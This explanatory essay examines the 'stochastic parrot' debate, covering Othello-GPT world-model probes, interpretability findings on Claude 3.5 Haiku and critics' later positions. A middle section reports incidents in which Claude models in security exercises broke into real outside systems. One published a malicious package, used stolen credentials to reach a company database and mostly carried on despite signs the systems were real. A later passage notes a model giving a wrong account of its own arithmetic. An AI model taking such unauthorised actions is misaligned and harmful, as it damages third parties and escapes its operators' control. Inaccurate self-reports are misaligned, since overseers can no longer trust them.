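
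"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" treats the lack of understanding as part of the danger, because people trust fluent text even when nobody behind it has earned that trust. Willison (2023) quotes its warning that software built to mimic people believably could "bring risk of extreme harms". Its authors' reply to the pause letter comes close to arguing that a system without a mind cannot cause a catastrophe, since it dismisses the catastrophe along with the "imaginary" minds that were supposed to cause it. That argument requires showing that only a mind could cause a catastrophe, which they did not try to do.

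### Break-ins during safety tests

Events in 2026 gave a practical example. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises with made-up targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

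Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic took this as a sign that the model believed it, but in September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on the model's own words. When its researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The model had intruded into the security company's database whether or not it understood what it was doing, but people who agree with Hinton might say that it half knew, while those who agree with Bender might say that there was nobody there to know anything.

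What happens inside a model still matters for preventing the next case. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it, assuming the exercise allowed this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. They could measure that difference without deciding whether either model understood anything.

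The skeptics' reply had already appeared in the Stochastic Parrots team's response to the pause letter, which said that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom 2023). This fits the break-ins well, because people set up the exercises, left the connection open and ran the models without the public versions' safeguards. Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. When the company describes its software as reckless, readers can easily forget that people were running it.

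The reply covers responsibility better than control. In Scientific American in August 2023, Hanna and Bender argued that research and policy should focus on "not using this technology to hurt people", but nobody was using Claude to hurt the security company. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. The incidents Anthropic disclosed from July onwards substantiate at least the claim that its models can attack real systems.

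Making Anthropic answerable gives it a strong reason to prevent such attacks, but it also has to know what its models will do. Its tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. In a later simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

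## Is the description still true? Evidence and revisions up to 2026

People use "stochastic parrot" to make some claims that experiments can test and others that depend on definitions. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* lists at least seven distinct claims and describes grouping them under one phrase as useful to critics of LLMs. The grouping also helps the critics' opponents, who can refute the weakest claim and treat the others as refuted.

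Experiments can test whether a model only recombines text it has seen and whether it lacks a world model. They reveal much less about communicative intent, or about meaning, which Bender and Koller define in terms of intent.

### A network that learned a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a world model in a setting small enough to check. They used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line. They trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "A4", much like a sentence in a language of 60 words. The researchers gave the network no description of the board, the discs or the rules, and trained it only to predict the next move.

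After training, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before. To test whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it had not been trained on.

Legal play alone doesn't prove that the network kept track of the board, since it could have learned many rules of thumb about which moves follow which. The researchers therefore used probes, small separate programs that learn to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Here the probes had to report whether each square was empty, black or white. One kind, a linear probe, could only add up weighted signals, while a nonlinear probe could combine them in more complicated ways. A probe that always answered "empty"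 would have been wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rates at any layer of each network:

| | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison with the untrained network matters because a probe can compute part of the board from whatever traces of the moves a network preserves. The nonlinear probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network and hardly ever on the one trained on random games, so training had produced a record of the board.

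The network might still not have used this record to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity partway through its calculation until the probe read one square differently, for instance as black instead of white, and then let the network finish. If it was using the record, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted as errors the legal moves it left out and the illegal ones it included. Judged against the altered board, its predictions across 1,000 positions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases they chose boards that no legal game could reach, so memorised games cannot explain why the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

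Later researchers strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same trained network, where the first team's linear probes had done badly. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that different models had learned similar features.

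All this undermines the 2021 paper's reason for denying a world model, which was that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Othello-GPT's training data didn't include that either, and the system still formed a model of the board. But Othello is a very easy case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while a newspaper leaves out most of what happened that day. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the world a chatbot represents. It also doesn't address the claim about intent, since Othello-GPT wasn't trying to communicate anything.

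### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simpler model that approximates it using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or rabbits. They traced which features activated which others, then tested the resulting explanation by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

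In one test, the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". The same interventions at other points in the couplet had no effect on the final word. The researchers also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

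A member of the team gave a smaller example in the online discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Claude answers "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", it must already have chosen a word that begins with a vowel. So a model that writes one word at a time may need to look more than one word ahead. This supports Hinton's argument that good prediction requires more than it seems to.

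Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool failed to detect the planning. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The replacement model also doesn't explain how the original model selects which earlier words to draw on. The study shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans, but it doesn't establish how often.

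It also contains some of the best evidence for calling a model a parrot. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it gave a fluent and plausible but wrong answer, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers think it learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and to add by a separate process.

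The feature for the memorised fact about 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and when it worked out a journal's year from the volume number. Shortcuts and reasoning could contribute to the same answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used a direct shortcut but also went through a representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". "Only a parrot" and "it reasons like us" are both too simple as descriptions of a system that works like this.

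### The debate at the museum

Two days before Anthropic published that study, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California about whether LLMs really understand or just mimic their training data. Bubeck was lead author on a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in LLMs.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, which nobody can assess while companies hide their training data. A good answer may look like reasoning when it only reflects how closely the model fits text it has already seen. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, do not show understanding, although he thought they showed remarkable progress. He said understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", and people can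 judge it only by talking to a system and seeing how deep it can go. He suggested they ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something, and ended by calling the models both parrot and spark.

Bender's demand about training data is fair, and it is why the Othello work is so useful. Li and colleagues knew every game their network had seen, so they could remove a quarter of the possibilities and see what happened. Bubeck's suggestion is a much weaker argument that models understand, because a textbook can also help people understand things without understanding them itself.

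Bubeck also said that models had advanced from school mathematics to tackling problems that no person can solve alone. He thought the models might make breakthroughs, but that people would not accept these until they fully understood them.

Whether achievements like these refute the claim that models only recombine their training text depends on what "recombine" means. If it means that models only superficially rearrange what they have read, Othello-GPT already counts against the claim, because it could predict the legal moves on boards that no game could produce. If it means that models build new things from patterns they have learned, the claim is true, but it is also true of mathematicians, who build proofs from techniques they have learned.

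### Training after prediction

The journalist Kelsey Piper has raised a different objection, that training a model further after it has learned to predict text changes what the model is. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also reward models for correct answers when a program can check them, as with maths problems.

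In the toy table of word counts, for example, "bird" follows "the" with probability 1/4. Suppose readers liked sentences about birds, and someone raised the probability to 1/2. The program would still be stochastic, but the probability would now reflect both what readers wanted and how often "bird" followed "the" in the original text.

Piper's objection therefore works against the 2021 definition, in which the probabilities describe how pieces of the training text combine, but not against the claim about intent. Adjusting probabilities to please readers does not give the program anything to communicate.

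The objection also applies to the claim that the text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio, an artist and critic who broadly sides with the 2021 paper, went through the defining passage line by line in October 2026 and found this part the hardest to accept. He argues that a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader, for example through RLHF, though he does not believe that a model itself imagines its reader.

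He also sees an easy rebuttal to the paper's statement that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, since much of the internet consists of people doing that. He answers that the data preserves people's words but not their intent, which defends the paper's claim about intent but not its wording.

### What the authors say now

In March 2026, Mitchell published a post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". The 2021 paper was about language models, not everything that companies sell as AI, so limiting the phrase to language models narrows the slogan but keeps the original claim. The post is therefore not a retraction, although its title sounds like one. Bender rejects the term "AI" altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argues that people use it as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not.

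It is harder to say whether the authors meant the phrase to describe what models can do. Bender revisited the paper in an interview with IEEE Spectrum in June 2026, but she had already extended the claim in a lecture in November 2024. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that people might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Her slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), contrast LLMs with older chatbots, whose developers linked each kind of request to a specific, appropriate action.

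She may have meant that nothing in a model's design guarantees a true answer. That is a sensible warning, and models still make things up. But the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball wrongly suggests that models are right no more often than chance. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its two routes together determined the answer, 95.

Salvaggio's *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (February 2026) defends the phrase while accepting that the technology is advancing. Models now write code, run it and rewrite it until it works, but he thinks the 2021 description still holds, and he calls a group of interacting agents a "stochastic flock". He argues that critics' arguments never depended on the software being useless. He imagines a household budget program that works for the single man who made it, but contains a fixed number that leads to overdraft fees when a single mother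 uses it. A program like this can do harm because it works well enough for people to share it.

Bender did not welcome Salvaggio's help. In *On Flocks*, a later post, he reproduces a public exchange in which she objected to his first sentence, "AI technology is advancing". She asked how he was measuring the advance, and what he thought the models could do that she and her co-authors denied. He replied that they could generate text, code or images on request, and that the results were sometimes what people had asked for. He writes that he still couldn't tell where they disagreed. She also told him that misogyny had something to do with the hostility to this particular metaphor, and he agreed.

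Salvaggio reads the phrase as a technical description of what people can reliably infer from a model's output, not as "an indictment of what the system could do". This reading fits the claim about intent very well but the rest of the defining passage less well, because whether a system has a world model affects what it can do.

In his October reading, Salvaggio tries to defend that part too. He allows that a model may have a model of "its own world", made of the way people speak, but argues that this differs from contact with the actual world. Even if a chatbot can look up whether a train has left, it receives the timetable as more text. He also points out that the passage describes what the text is grounded in, not what the model contains. But Othello-GPT's moves did depend on its internal board, since editing the board changed the moves. Those moves fail to be grounded in a model of the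 world only if grounding requires some contact with a real board. That is a possible definition, but it makes the claim much narrower, and no probe could refute it.

### What is left if nothing can refute it

A claim can be useful even if no result could refute it. When a colleague says a theorem is true, her listeners trust her partly because she means it and will be held responsible if she is wrong. They can't rely on either when a language model makes the claim, so they need to check it or find a person or company that will take responsibility for it.

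But the claim that models lack intent cannot be used to predict whether the next model will prove a theorem, plan a rhyme or break into a company's database. People who use "stochastic parrot" to predict that models will fail are relying on the claims about recombination and world models, which have held up poorly.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, would rather ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost" than whether LLMs work. They criticise people who use the phrase only to counter hype, and people who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. They want to keep the phrase as a precise account of what people give up when they hand their thinking to a machine. That is a reasonable use for it, but showing what people lose will take evidence about people, which the word "parrot" doesn't provide.

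The definitions are also open to dispute. Salvaggio has what he calls a small quibble with the words "without any reference to meaning", because in media studies, among other fields, a text can have meaning whether or not anyone intended it. He tells audiences that he thinks the text has meaning, but he also thinks the difference can be resolved. He has more trouble with the phrase's reputation. After defending "stochastic parrots" in San Francisco to a room of people who design AI agents, he concluded that people often stop listening once they hear the phrase.
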